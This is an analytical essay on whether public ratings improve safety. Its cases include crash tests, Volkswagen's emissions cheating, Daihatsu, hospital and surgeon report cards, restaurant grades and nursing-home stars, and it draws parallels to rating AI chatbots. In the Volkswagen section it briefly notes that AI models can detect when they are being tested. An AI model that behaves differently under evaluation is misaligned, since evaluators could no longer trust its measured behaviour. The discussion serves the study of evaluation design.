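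Safety technology would have spread somewhat without ratings, because airbags and better steel became affordable and carmakers knew how to use them. That could explain a slow general improvement, but it doesn't explain well why cars improved so quickly in small overlap crashes in particular. Lawsuits are harder to rule out, because none of these studies measures them. A carmaker that fears being sued has a reason to make every crash survivable, whether or not anyone tests it. But a published poor grade could also make a lawsuit more dangerous for the carmaker, in which case the threat of being sued is part of how the rating works.

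It is also possible that safer drivers choose safer cars. Someone who reads crash ratings may well drive more slowly. Teoh and Monfort reduced this problem by counting deaths per crash, so a car's death rate would not look lower just because its drivers avoided crashes. Adjusting for age and sex also helped, but they could not adjust for how fast each person was driving. Farmer's comparison of cars that hit each other head-on is more convincing on this point, because both drivers are in the same collision, even if one is careful and the other reckless.

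The evidence is therefore stronger for each of the two steps than for the total number of lives the ratings saved. Published grades changed designs, at least for the small overlap test, and the better designs reduced deaths. Nobody knows how many of the 48,352 people would have survived without the ratings, but the ratings probably saved more than a few.

### The case against the US frontal test

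A paper published in 2024 argues that the government's 35 mph test has had no real-world relevance for about twenty years. It compares 31 NCAP crashes of small and midsize cars from model years around 1980, 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2020. The test mattered at first. Between the 1980 and 1990 cars, a standard measure of head injury fell by 40% for the driver dummy and 68% for the passenger dummy, as carmakers strengthened the structure around the cabin and improved the belts. Changes after 1990 were mostly too small to distinguish from chance, even as cars gained more elaborate airbags and belts. According to the paper, carmakers spent those later decades merely "tuning" their cars to earn stars.

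The paper reports that in real frontal crashes, 1.66% of belted drivers suffered a serious or fatal injury in cars from model years 1961 to 1989, and 1.39% in cars from 2010 to 2021. The difference was not statistically significant. The proposed explanation is that crashes as severe as the test are rare. They involve 0.33% of belted occupants in frontal crashes and account for 8.6% of the severe injuries, while half of the severe injuries happen when the car slows by less than about 26 mph. A stiffer car protects people better in a fast crash because the cabin keeps its shape, but it stops more abruptly in a slower crash, which may hurt frail people more.

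The worked example in the previous section had the same problem. It would be an alarming precedent if it had happened in the world's best-known safety rating.

However, the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The standard errors on the two injury rates are 0.37 and 0.33 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall in risk of about three quarters to a substantial rise, including an improvement of 12%. The rates also aren't adjusted for driver age or crash severity.

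The claim about slower crashes also depends partly on an assumption. The paper estimates that, if later crashes had carried the risks of 1988 to 1991, there would have been 9,144 more severe injuries at high speeds but 8,959 fewer at low speeds, so the gains and losses nearly cancel out. But it had no earlier figures for crashes below 20 mph, so it assumed that the risk there used to be 60% lower, and this assumption accounts for a little over half of the 8,959. The calculation does not establish that stiffer cars injure people at low speed, though the possibility deserves a proper study.

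Researchers have argued about NCAP since it began. In 1983 Grush and colleagues found that drivers died at nearly the same rate in cars that met the test's head-injury limit (207 deaths per million car-years) as in cars that exceeded it (217). In 1994 Kahane studied 396 real head-on collisions for NHTSA and found that belted drivers had a 15% to 25% lower risk of death in cars with good scores. Libertiny objected a year later that the differences between good and poor scores were too small to guide buyers.

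The recent exchange is more political. In an article that proposed cutting NHTSA's budget by 60%, David Viano, chief editor of the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, made the same complaint that carmakers chase stars. Safety Research & Strategies' *Why NHTSA Matters* responded that the proposals would take the agency back 25 years.

Even if the 2024 paper is right, it criticizes only one frontal test at one speed. It doesn't address the evidence on side crashes or small-overlap crashes, and it acknowledges that the frontal test made a real difference in its first decade. A rater could conclude from it that a test should change once everyone has learned to pass it.

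### Why carmakers took the ratings seriously

Insurers have paid $600 million over the years for IIHS and its sister institute, which analyses insurance claims. IIHS can change its tests without asking carmakers because they don't fund it. When it designed its side crash test, it chose a tall barrier shaped like the front of an SUV, and told carmakers and NHTSA afterwards. NHTSA, by contrast, generally publishes a proposal and invites comments before making changes.

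All the raters worked hard to publicize their results. NHTSA's stars appear on the window price stickers of new cars. IIHS films its crashes to broadcast quality and has worked with the television programme *Dateline NBC*. Euro NCAP has displayed wrecked cars in prominent public places. Carmakers told GAO that the results had become an important marketing tool, and many advertised their five stars, so they presumably thought buyers cared. How much ratings affect sales is a separate question, with its own evidence. Fleet buyers can go further and refuse to consider any car below a certain grade, though none of the studies above separates their influence from that of ordinary buyers.

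Carmakers can also run the test on prototypes, although results vary somewhat from crash to crash. In the early 1980s, NHTSA crashed 14 Chevrolet Citations built consecutively on the production line. The standard deviation was about 10% of the average for the driver's chest readings and 26% for the head-injury measure. Crashing two similar cars once each could therefore rank them in the wrong order. Still, engineers know exactly what the test will be and can tell whether a new design has made a large difference.

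Crash raters' most useful asset may be an independent record of what their tests miss. NHTSA keeps a census of fatal crashes on American public roads, and IIHS used its knowledge of fatal crashes to find the small overlap problem in cars that already had top grades. Chatbot raters have no comparable census of people who came to harm after a conversation, so even if every product earned full marks, they would have no systematic way to find what their tests had missed.

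### When nearly every car gets top marks

By 2004 the average car earned about 4.6 stars for the driver in the US frontal test. More than 95% of that year's crash tests earned four or five stars, and GAO warned that the programme gave carmakers little incentive to improve further. The National Consumers League's *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program* calls the stars a "participation trophy". The stars could also mislead. IIHS gave 27 vehicles its lowest grade for side crashes, mostly because they lacked side airbags, but NHTSA gave 21 of them four or five stars for side protection. NHTSA's test used a lower barrier, and its side rating left out head injuries.

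IIHS has mostly avoided this by replacing or retiring tests that every car passes. It dropped its roof test in 2022, when nearly all vehicles were rated good, and it has introduced harder versions of its original front and side crash tests. To earn the Top Safety Pick award in 2026, a car needs good grades in the front and side crash tests, headlights rated at least acceptable on every version sold, and at least an acceptable grade for avoiding pedestrians. The higher award, Top Safety Pick+, requires a good grade for avoiding pedestrians and at least an acceptable one for avoiding other vehicles.

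The government programme has moved more slowly. In December 2015 Congress ordered NHTSA to begin the process of putting crash-avoidance information on window stickers, according to NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program* (2018). Nine years later the agency announced new tests, including ones for blind-spot warning and automatic pedestrian braking, to start with model year 2026. It postponed them to 2027 after carmakers asked for more time, Claims Journal (2025) reported. In August 2026 NHTSA proposed a further delay of one year for a crash-avoidance rating and two years for updated crash ratings and a revised window sticker, according to PRIA's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), a summary of the official notice. The proposal would also drop two older tests, one for rollovers and one for side airbags. The public had until mid-October to comment.

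Some new results are out, but they are pass or fail. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, has pointed out that the system has no star rating for easy comparison. For pedestrian protection, NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) says the agency proposed to start by identifying vehicles that meet its criteria, although Euro NCAP, whose methods it largely borrowed, publishes a comparative rating. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* announced in September 2026 that 102 models from 10 manufacturers had passed. A car's page on the agency's website can also show "not submitted", which buyers must interpret for themselves.

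## How carmakers designed for the test

IIHS rated Toyota's RAV4 poor in its small overlap test in 2013 and rated the 2015 version good. The newer version did protect the driver better. But Toyota had strengthened only the driver's side, which was the side IIHS tested, so the front passenger had roughly the same protection as before.

This is test-specific optimisation. Toyota would have been gaming the test if it had sent IIHS a specially strengthened RAV4 that nobody could buy. Carmakers have done both, though the best-known cases of gaming involve tests required by law rather than ratings.

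### The untested passenger side

By 2015 IIHS engineers had noticed that some cars had extra structure at the front left but not the front right. Mays (2015), in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*, asked every major carmaker about it. GM, Nissan and Ford did not respond, and Toyota called the information proprietary. Honda said it protected both sides equally. Fiat Chrysler said it designed for real-world safety, "not third-party testing regimens".

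IIHS then ran the same 40 mph crash test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side grades. Only one would have earned a good passenger-side grade, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

| SUV | Passenger-side grade | What IIHS saw |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar structure and results on both sides |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Structure held equally well, but the dummy's head slid between two airbags |
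| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion into the cabin |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Looked symmetrical, but had much more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Looked symmetrical, but had much more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion, and the door hinge pillar tore off |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion, and the door opened |

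In a small overlap crash, the force goes through the front wheel and suspension into the footwell. *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014) identified three ways carmakers had dealt with this: reinforcing the cabin, making the fender area absorb energy, or adding parts that catch the barrier and push the car sideways off it. Some of these changes are obvious once the bumper cover is off, as on the RAV4 and the Rogue. Others, such as stronger steel or a few extra millimetres of thickness, are invisible, and IIHS thinks Subaru and Mazda probably made changes like these on the driver's side only.

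Some of the asymmetry has causes other than designing for the test. The structures that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's footwell, and the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V could be ordinary variation between crashes. Four of the seven vehicles still have a large structural difference between the two sides.

IIHS also ran the older 40% overlap test on the passenger side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did well enough for a good grade. IIHS attributed this to many of these models being sold around the world, including in countries that drive on the left, which run the 40% test on that side of the car. No other organisation ran the 25% test. The RAV4's passenger side was therefore good in the 40% crash, which some countries tested on that side, but poor in the 25% crash, which nobody tested there. The comparison is imperfect because the 40% crash is easier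 on the structure, but the RAV4's 13 inches are hard to explain without the influence of testing.

Toyota's choice is also hard to fault. The company said in *IIHS Finds Front Passenger Gets Less Crash Protection, May Add New Test* (Meier, 2016) that it had acted on the driver's side immediately rather than wait to re-engineer both sides. IIHS's chief research officer, David Zuby, said the institute had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. Many cars that crash have no front passenger. By mid-2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good grade. There is no sign that front passengers ended up worse off than before, but they missed an improvement. More than 1,600 of them died in frontal crashes in 2014.

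Ford's design choice for the F-150 pickup is harder to defend. IIHS normally tests only the best-selling body style, which for the 2015 F-150 was the crew cab, with four full doors. It earned a good grade in the small overlap test. When people asked about the extended cab, which has smaller rear doors, IIHS tested that too and graded it marginal. The dashboard jammed against the dummy's legs and the steering column moved back nearly 8 inches. Zuby said Ford had added structure to the crew cab to earn the grade and an award, but had left it off the extended cab (IIHS, 2015). This time it was drivers who went without the added protection, and they could reasonably assume the good grade applied to their truck. Ford reinforced the extended cab for the following model year, and its grade rose to good, according to Consumer Reports. IIHS responded by testing the two most popular body styles of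 every large pickup.

### How later models scored

IIHS introduced a passenger-side rating in 2017 and required a good or acceptable grade for its top award in 2018. Of the first 13 midsize cars rated, ten were good, one was acceptable and two were marginal (IIHS, *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings*, 2017). None had the serious structural weakness of the RAV4 or the Rogue, and the main remaining problem was airbags that let the passenger's head slip past. The head of the research thought some manufacturers had clearly been paying attention since the 2016 results. But these cars were newer and different models from those tested in 2016, so the comparison overstates how much manufacturers had fixed in a year.

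Progress was uneven. Two of the eight midsize SUVs in the 2018 round, the Ford Explorer and Jeep Grand Cherokee, were rated poor, and the Jeep's passenger door came open (Gray, 2018). An IIHS spokesman told Michigan Public (2018) that the companies may have launched both vehicles before the test existed. Pickups also lagged. Toyota redesigned the RAV4 for 2019, and it earned a good rating on both sides. By 2023 nearly every vehicle IIHS tested was rated good on both, and since 2024 IIHS has given the two sides a single rating.

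The institute found the gap and rated cars on it, and carmakers closed it in about six years. The number of lives involved seems small so far, by the institute's own estimate.

### Tuning for one severe crash

The RAV4's passengers missed out on an improvement. Designing for the tested crash could plausibly also make people less safe in other crashes, which would be worse. A belt and airbag have to stop a person before they hit the steering wheel, so in a 35 mph crash into a wall, the belt has to hold hard. In a milder crash, the same belt may press on the chest harder than it needs to, when a softer belt would let the person move farther forward and still stop them in time. About 98% of frontal crashes in the United States happen at lower speeds than the government's test.

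Hoffenson and Papalambros, in *The Impact of Safety Standards and Policies on Optimal Automobile Design*, used computer models of vehicles and occupants to simulate a carmaker optimising its design for a crash test. They then estimated how many people would be seriously injured across the range of speeds at which Americans crash. Compared with designing for a 35 mph test, designing for a 30 mph test cut expected serious injuries by 21%, while designing for a 40 mph test raised them by 11%.

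Hoffenson, Frischknecht and Papalambros (2012) added buyers to the analysis in a follow-up, *A Market Systems Analysis of the U.S. Sport Utility Vehicle Market*. They asked 407 people to choose between hypothetical SUVs, and used the answers to predict which vehicles would sell if all of them became safer. In this simulation, the slower test cut serious injuries from 4,910 to 4,274 a year, or 13%, compared with 21% in the earlier study. They attribute the smaller benefit to buyers who respond to the extra safety by choosing lighter vehicles. But the average SUV in the simulation became only 8 kg lighter, which by their equation changes the risk of injury by about a third of one percent. Most of the difference between the two studies probably has another cause, perhaps the mix of vehicles in each.

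The studies show that the trade-off could be large, but not that it is. Their simulated carmaker is designed only to do well in one test, whereas real carmakers also have to do well in the IIHS crash tests and meet the law. The studies also count serious injuries rather than deaths, and more people might die at 45 mph in a car tuned for 30 mph. If either figure held for real cars, it would be a serious criticism of the US frontal test and would fit the 2024 argument that carmakers spent decades tuning cars to earn stars.

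Mueller and colleagues compared eight models before and after their makers redesigned them for the small overlap test. The redesigns reduced intrusion by 6 to 45 cm. But the heavier reinforcement also made the cars stop more abruptly, and in three models the risk of injury rose because the belts and airbags did not compensate well enough. The rater could detect this problem because the dummy's readings count towards the grade, but it would miss the same problem in a type of crash it doesn't test.

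The tests also miss harm to people outside the car. Public Citizen, a US consumer group, thought a government crash test at a higher speed could save lives in high-speed crashes, but warned that carmakers might protect their own customers at the expense of anyone those customers hit.

### Volkswagen's test-recognising software

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests. US law limits how much nitrogen oxide, a pollutant that damages the lungs, a car may emit. Laboratories check this by running the car on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. If these matched the test, the car ran its full emissions controls. On the road, the software reduced those controls, and the car emitted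 up to 40 times the legal limit. AI models can sometimes detect tests too, although usually nobody has programmed them to.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research non-profit, exposed this while trying to show European regulators that American diesels were clean. In 2013 it paid a team at West Virginia University to drive three of them with portable measuring equipment. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW was mostly within it. Both Volkswagens passed when tested in a Californian government laboratory.

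Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and carried out a recall that did not solve the problem. It admitted the cheating in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its diesels for the next model year. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software. In the United States, the company agreed to a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, which included buying cars back, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty and accepted a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. The emissions limit was a minimum standard for selling a car, and Volkswagen could not have sold these cars as built without cheating.

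### The gap between laboratory and road

Carmakers could do better in the laboratory than on the road without secret software. In Europe they had to measure each model's carbon dioxide emissions in a similar roller test. The ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* reports compared the official figures with fuel records from ordinary drivers and company fleets. In 2001, cars emitted about 8% more on the road than in the test. The gap was 38% in 2013, 40% in 2014, and 42% in 2015 and 2016, then fell to 39% in 2017.

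Over roughly the same period, from 2001 to 2015, the official average emissions of new European cars fell 29%, from about 170 grams per kilometre to about 120. Adding the gap between official and on-road emissions raises those figures to about 184 and 170, so emissions on the road fell by only about 7%.

Some of this was test-specific optimisation. A system that switches the engine off when the car stops does save fuel, but it saves more in a test where the car stands still for nearly a quarter of the time than on a motorway. Other methods were closer to gaming, even though the rules tolerated many of them. Carmakers could test an unusually light version of the car on a warm day with hard tyres, and then declare a figure up to 4% below the one they had measured, none of which reduced the fuel that customers' cars used. The test was a legal requirement, but its result also appeared on showroom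 labels and determined taxes in many countries, so for buyers it worked much like a rating.

### Daihatsu's safety tests

Daihatsu, Toyota's small-car subsidiary, cheated on crash tests. These too were legal tests that a model must pass before going on sale. After a whistleblower came forward, Daihatsu admitted in April 2023 that it had altered the inside lining of the front doors on test cars. The change made the lining less likely to break with a sharp edge when the side airbag went off. Dealerfloor's *Toyota admits subsidiary rigged safety test* explains that the cars on sale did not have this change. The case covered 88,123 vehicles sold outside Japan, most of them Toyota Yaris Ativs.

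The following month Daihatsu found that it had tested two hybrids sold in Japan, the Daihatsu Rocky and the Toyota Raize, and submitted the side-impact result from one side of the car for both. The law required a result for each side. Daihatsu stopped selling the two models, then crashed a Raize on the driver's side to check that customers were safe, according to Toyota's *Results of a Collision Test Conducted on the Driver's Side* (2023).

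An independent committee investigated for most of the year. Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) disclosed that the committee had found another 174 irregularities in 25 test categories, affecting 64 models. The oldest irregularity dated from 1989. Daihatsu suspended all shipments, the Japanese government withdrew its approval of three models, and Toyota replaced Daihatsu's president.

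Most of the cars met the standards anyway. CarSifu's *Toyota vows reform after affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal* names only two models whose side-crash results might have broken the law. The committee found that irregularities had become more common from 2014 and that staff were under so much pressure that they could not report problems to their superiors. Daihatsu seems to have cheated mainly to save time, which was not Volkswagen's motive. Retesting the cars for safety would often have missed the cheating, since many of them would have passed.

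### What raters and regulators changed

*New kinds of crash* have the best record. The passenger-side test is especially informative because it mirrors the old test, so a worse result points to the car's design rather than to a harder crash. Most new tests are harder. When IIHS raised the energy of its side crash by 82% in 2021, only one of 20 small SUVs earned a good rating, CBS News reported, although all 20 had earned one in the original test. Some of that drop would have happened even if no carmaker had designed for the old test.

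Pedestrian braking falls in between. IIHS began testing it in daylight in 2019, then added a night test in 2022 after finding that most systems worked badly in the dark, when most fatal pedestrian crashes happen (IIHS, 2025). The institute keeps finding such gaps. IIHS's *News releases* shows that in January 2026 only four of the first 18 small SUVs did well in a new test for neck injuries, less than four years after IIHS had retired the previous one.

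*Anonymous purchase* stops a carmaker from preparing a special car for the test. IIHS and NHTSA buy the cars they crash from dealers, which would have kept Daihatsu's altered door out of the test. It is hard to say how much cheating this prevents, because there is no record of the carmakers that decided against it. IIHS has made an exception to save money and time. If a car already has a good driver-side grade, the maker can submit video and data from its own passenger-side test, and IIHS runs occasional audits.

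Europe added on-road measurement, which had exposed Volkswagen, to the legal test for new models from September 2017. In 2014 the ICCT had found that 15 modern diesels emitted about seven times the nitrogen oxide limit on average. Diesels approved under the newer rules have generally stayed near or below the limit in independent road tests.

The results for carbon dioxide are less encouraging. Europe introduced a more realistic laboratory test at about the same time, but the ICCT estimated that the gap between official and real-world emissions under the new test grew from about 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022. New cars now have to record their fuel use, and in 2024 the European Commission reported that petrol and diesel cars from 2021 emitted about 20% more than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official figures, mainly because people charge them less often than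 the test assumes, which even a realistic laboratory test cannot measure.

*Surprise tests* make it risky to prepare for only one set of conditions. In its roof-strength test, IIHS picked the left or right side at random, so carmakers had to strengthen both. It considered doing the same for the small overlap crash before settling on a separate passenger-side test. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EPA told carmakers that it would test in conditions they could not predict. This extra testing helped uncover undisclosed emissions software, and in January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of fitting it to about 104,000 diesels. The company's US arm pleaded guilty in 2022.

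## What happened when hospitals, restaurants and other firms were rated

IIHS and NHTSA crash-test cars from every large carmaker, so nobody can compare rated carmakers with similar unrated ones. Hospitals allow a better comparison. In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers in Madison, Wisconsin, that buys health care jointly, published *QualityCounts*, a report on deaths and complications at 24 local hospitals. It listed the best hospitals first and the worst last. The Alliance put copies in the Madison newspaper, and employers mailed them to their staff.

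Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003) tested this with an experiment in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* They randomly gave each of the state's other 98 general hospitals either a private report on its own performance or no report. Nine months later they asked all three groups what they were doing to improve. Two years later, in *Hospital Performance Reports* (2005), they checked the results against state records.

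### Public and private reports in Wisconsin

Scores varied most in maternity care, so the researchers concentrated on that. Many hospitals thought haemorrhage after delivery explained their low scores.

| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of improvement activities in maternity care, out of seven | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Low-scoring hospitals working to reduce haemorrhage | 88% | 27% | 9% |
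| Low-scoring hospitals still worse than expected after two years | 1 of 8 | Two-thirds of 15 | Almost two-thirds of 12 |

The public group was the only one of the three in which most low-scoring hospitals recovered. Luck probably doesn't explain the difference, because a hospital that scores badly in an unlucky year will usually score better later, whether or not its scores are published. Low scorers that received a private report knew just as much about their own failings but were far less likely to act.

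The 24 hospitals in the public report were not chosen at random, and the Alliance may already have been pressing them to improve. Eight low scorers is also a small sample. When Hibbard and colleagues adjusted for hospital size and for how much the scores varied, public and private reports did about equally well, and both did better than no report. Public reports did better than private ones only when they left out one large hospital, which had got worse after the public report. It's hard to justify dropping a failure after seeing the result. The trial is good evidence that giving hospitals their results helps, but weaker evidence that publishing them helps more.

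Hospitals in the public report rated the validity of its data at 2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.6 among hospitals with a private report. The hospitals with the lowest scores were the most critical, but most of them then improved. A lab's criticism of its chatbot's rating is therefore poor evidence that the lab will ignore it.

The hospitals also did not lose patients. The researchers looked at 2,234 hospital stays and found no shift towards the better hospitals. More than 85% of local doctors practised only at the hospital they were aligned with, so changing hospital would usually have meant changing doctor too. The hospitals had correctly expected the report to affect their public image but not their market share. Two years later, people who had come across the report were still better than others at naming the good and bad hospitals.

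Hibbard and colleagues thought three features of *QualityCounts* were probably necessary: wide distribution, a layout that made the best and worst hospitals obvious, and the expectation of another report within a year or two. The Alliance never published a second report, so the hospitals seem to have responded to the mere prospect of one. *Employers' efforts to measure and improve hospital quality* (Mehrotra, Bodenheimer and Dudley, 2003) examined eleven communities with similar report cards. Some of the cards prompted improvement, but others had less effect because employers and hospitals fought over the goals, the methods and whether to publish.

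### Surgeons and polluters

If hospitals improved without losing patients, money can't be the whole explanation. Jonathan Kolstad tested this in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (2013), using report cards on heart surgeons in Pennsylvania. Surgeons might improve to attract patients, but they might also learn from the report cards that colleagues with similar patients have fewer deaths, and want to catch up even if no patient would notice. Kolstad estimated how patients choose surgeons to work out how much each surgeon stood to gain from better results. Surgeons' response to information that was new to them and unrelated to patient demand was four times as large as their response to profit.

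The figure of four depends on his model of how patients choose, so it is less certain than the general finding that surgeons cared about more than income. A surgeon's report card is also unusually personal, whereas no single engineer is responsible for how a chatbot replies to a suicidal user, so a bad score may affect a lab's staff less.

Companies also respond to ratings, at least to bad ones. KLD Research & Analytics was an early agency that rated US companies on their environmental and social records, mainly for investors. It later began rating many more companies, and *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) used this expansion to study several hundred companies around that time. Companies that received poor environmental ratings later improved more than those that received better ratings or none. The response was stronger where improvement was cheap or the company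 had more to gain from it.

Chance may explain part of this. A company that has an unusually dirty year is more likely to get a poor rating, and will probably pollute less the next year anyway. Comparing it with unrated companies removes this problem only if some of them had equally bad years.

The evidence on companies with good ratings is less encouraging. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, which found that favourable ratings led companies to do worse afterwards. But according to Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters*, Sharkey and Bromley studied companies that KLD added between 2001 and 2004 and found that being rated prompted a response whatever the rating was.

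One reason for the disagreement could be that KLD's praise did not mean much. *How well do social ratings actually measure corporate social responsibility?*, by Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, compared the ratings with companies' records. The "concerns" that KLD listed summarised past pollution fairly well, and companies with more of them went on to pollute slightly more. The "strengths" did not predict either pollution or breaches of the rules, so investors who relied on them were not rewarding companies for cleaner records.

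### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

For about fifteen years, the best-known evidence that a rating could improve public health came from restaurants. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window, starting in January 1998. Inspectors had already been scoring kitchens for years, and the displayed grades let customers see the results.

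Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* analysed 13,544 restaurants and reported that inspection scores rose by about 5%. It also reported that a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more revenue than it would have with a B, whereas hygiene scores had previously made no difference to revenue. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% relative to the rest of California, but a second analysis, by Simon, Leslie and colleagues, put the fall at 13.1%.

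Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world then adopted restaurant grades. The finding on illness was cited in 61% of the policy debates identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019). While designing their own trial in Seattle, Ho and his colleagues collected more years of California data to learn how much hospital admissions normally vary, and found that the 20% fall did not hold up.

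Southern California had just had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which investigators traced mainly to a single egg ranch. Cases peaked around 1994 and then fell across the region. Between 1994 and 1999, cases per 100,000 people fell from 25.2 to 11.8 in Los Angeles and from 24.8 to 11.0 in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. In 1998, when Los Angeles began grading restaurants, cases fell by 20% there and by 41% in Orange County. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which had no such outbreak, and their data began in 1995, after the peak.

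Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test. They applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found the same "effect". The original model was also flawed because it used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as a comparison, and outside Los Angeles these did not follow the same trend as foodborne illness. When Ho and colleagues corrected this and compared Los Angeles with its neighbours, the effect disappeared.

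In their 2019 reply, Jin and Leslie accepted that Los Angeles looked no different from the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have made restaurants safer in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho thought this implausible in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (2019), because the region covers more than 55,000 square miles. Inspectors also needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles, so an effect that spread outwards should have appeared there first and in other counties later. Instead, the estimated effect appeared everywhere in the first quarter of 1998, which the egg ranch explains much better than the grades do.

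Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings, on inspection scores and revenue, and nobody has overturned them. But the rise in scores is now weaker evidence that kitchens became cleaner. Jin and Leslie recognised that inspectors might simply have become more lenient, and they used the fall in illness to argue that hygiene had really improved. Without that fall, leniency remains a possible explanation. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% when the programme began to 83% by 2003. An inspector who knows that a B will cost the owner money has a reason to be generous when a restaurant is close to an A.

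The trial in Seattle and surrounding King County is more convincing because the health department introduced grades in different areas in a random order. Ho's team reported in 2018 that the grades had no appreciable effect on illness, hospital admissions or food handling. Illness is rare and varies a lot, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. New York City had a more favourable result after it introduced letter grades in 2010. Salmonella infections then fell by 5.3% a year, a trend not seen in the rest of the state, according to Food Safety Magazine. But the same kind of comparison, between a city and the rest of its state, went wrong in Los Angeles.

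Another problem with voluntary grades is that even firms with good grades may not disclose them. Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants decide whether to have their grades posted online. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that, contrary to the unraveling argument, only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Some of the cleanest restaurants withheld theirs, perhaps because they thought their reputation was good enough without a grade.

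### Avoiding the sickest patients

Surgeons can improve their death rates by turning away patients who are likely to die, whereas restaurants can't improve their hygiene grades by turning away customers. New York began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery around 1990. Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that the state's death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, had fallen by 41% in about three years. Publication may not have caused this drop, because Ghali and colleagues found in 1997 that deaths had fallen by a similar amount in Massachusetts, which published no report cards.

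The adjustment for illness can also fail. Hospitals report how ill each patient was, and a surgeon can see signs of frailty that the database leaves out. If two patients look equally ill in the records, the surgeon can expect a better rating from operating on the stronger one.

In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues examined whether report cards led surgeons to avoid the sickest patients. They compared elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania, before and after the report cards, with patients in other states over the same period. As Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) explains, they measured how ill bypass patients had been on average. After the report cards, bypass patients in the two states were healthier, relative to those elsewhere, than before, as one would expect if surgeons were avoiding the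 sickest.

To see whether patients gained overall, the researchers followed everyone who had a heart attack, including those whom surgeons turned down. Hospitals can't choose who belongs to this group. Sicker patients became more likely to go to better hospitals, but costs rose and outcomes got worse, particularly for the sickest. The researchers concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

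Chen and Meinecke (2012) question this conclusion in *Do health care report cards cause providers to select patients*. They studied a period in the early 1990s when Pennsylvania surgeons knew that the state was collecting data but patients couldn't yet see any report cards. This let them separate surgeons' choice of patients from patients' choice of surgeons. They found almost no change in deaths among bypass patients, and took this to mean that surgeons had neither improved nor become more selective. If so, some of the change that Dranove and colleagues detected may have come after this period, or from patients' choice of surgeons.

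The two studies cover different years and use different data, so they do not directly contradict each other. I think selection probably happened, but its size is uncertain. The surgeons Kolstad studied also worked in Pennsylvania, and a surgeon could both try harder with each patient and decline a few of the riskiest.

### Nursing homes that reported their own data

The US government has rated nursing homes from one to five stars since 2008. Government inspectors supplied one part of the rating, and the homes originally supplied the other two, on staffing and residents' health.

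*Winning at All Costs* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018) concluded that some California nursing homes had inflated the parts of their ratings that they reported themselves. Homes with better ratings made more money, which gave them a motive to inflate. In 2018 the government began using payroll records instead of homes' own reports to measure staffing. Seven in ten homes then showed lower staffing than before, and the average fell by 12%, according to an analysis by Kaiser Health News.

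The measure of antipsychotic use went wrong in a different way. Some nursing homes use these drugs to sedate residents with dementia, although the drugs raise their risk of death. The government started publishing each home's rate of use in 2012 and counted it towards the stars from 2015. The measure excluded residents with schizophrenia, because antipsychotics are a standard treatment for them, so a home could improve its rating by recording a diagnosis of schizophrenia.

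The New York Times reported in 2021 that the share of nursing home residents diagnosed with schizophrenia had risen by 70% since 2012, to one in nine. The condition usually begins in early adulthood and affects fewer than one person in a hundred. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general compared homes' records with Medicare claims, which doctors and hospitals submit for payment. The number of residents whose home had recorded schizophrenia, but whose claims did not include the diagnosis, nearly tripled between 2015 and 2019. Some of the overall rise may have come from homes admitting more people with serious mental illness.

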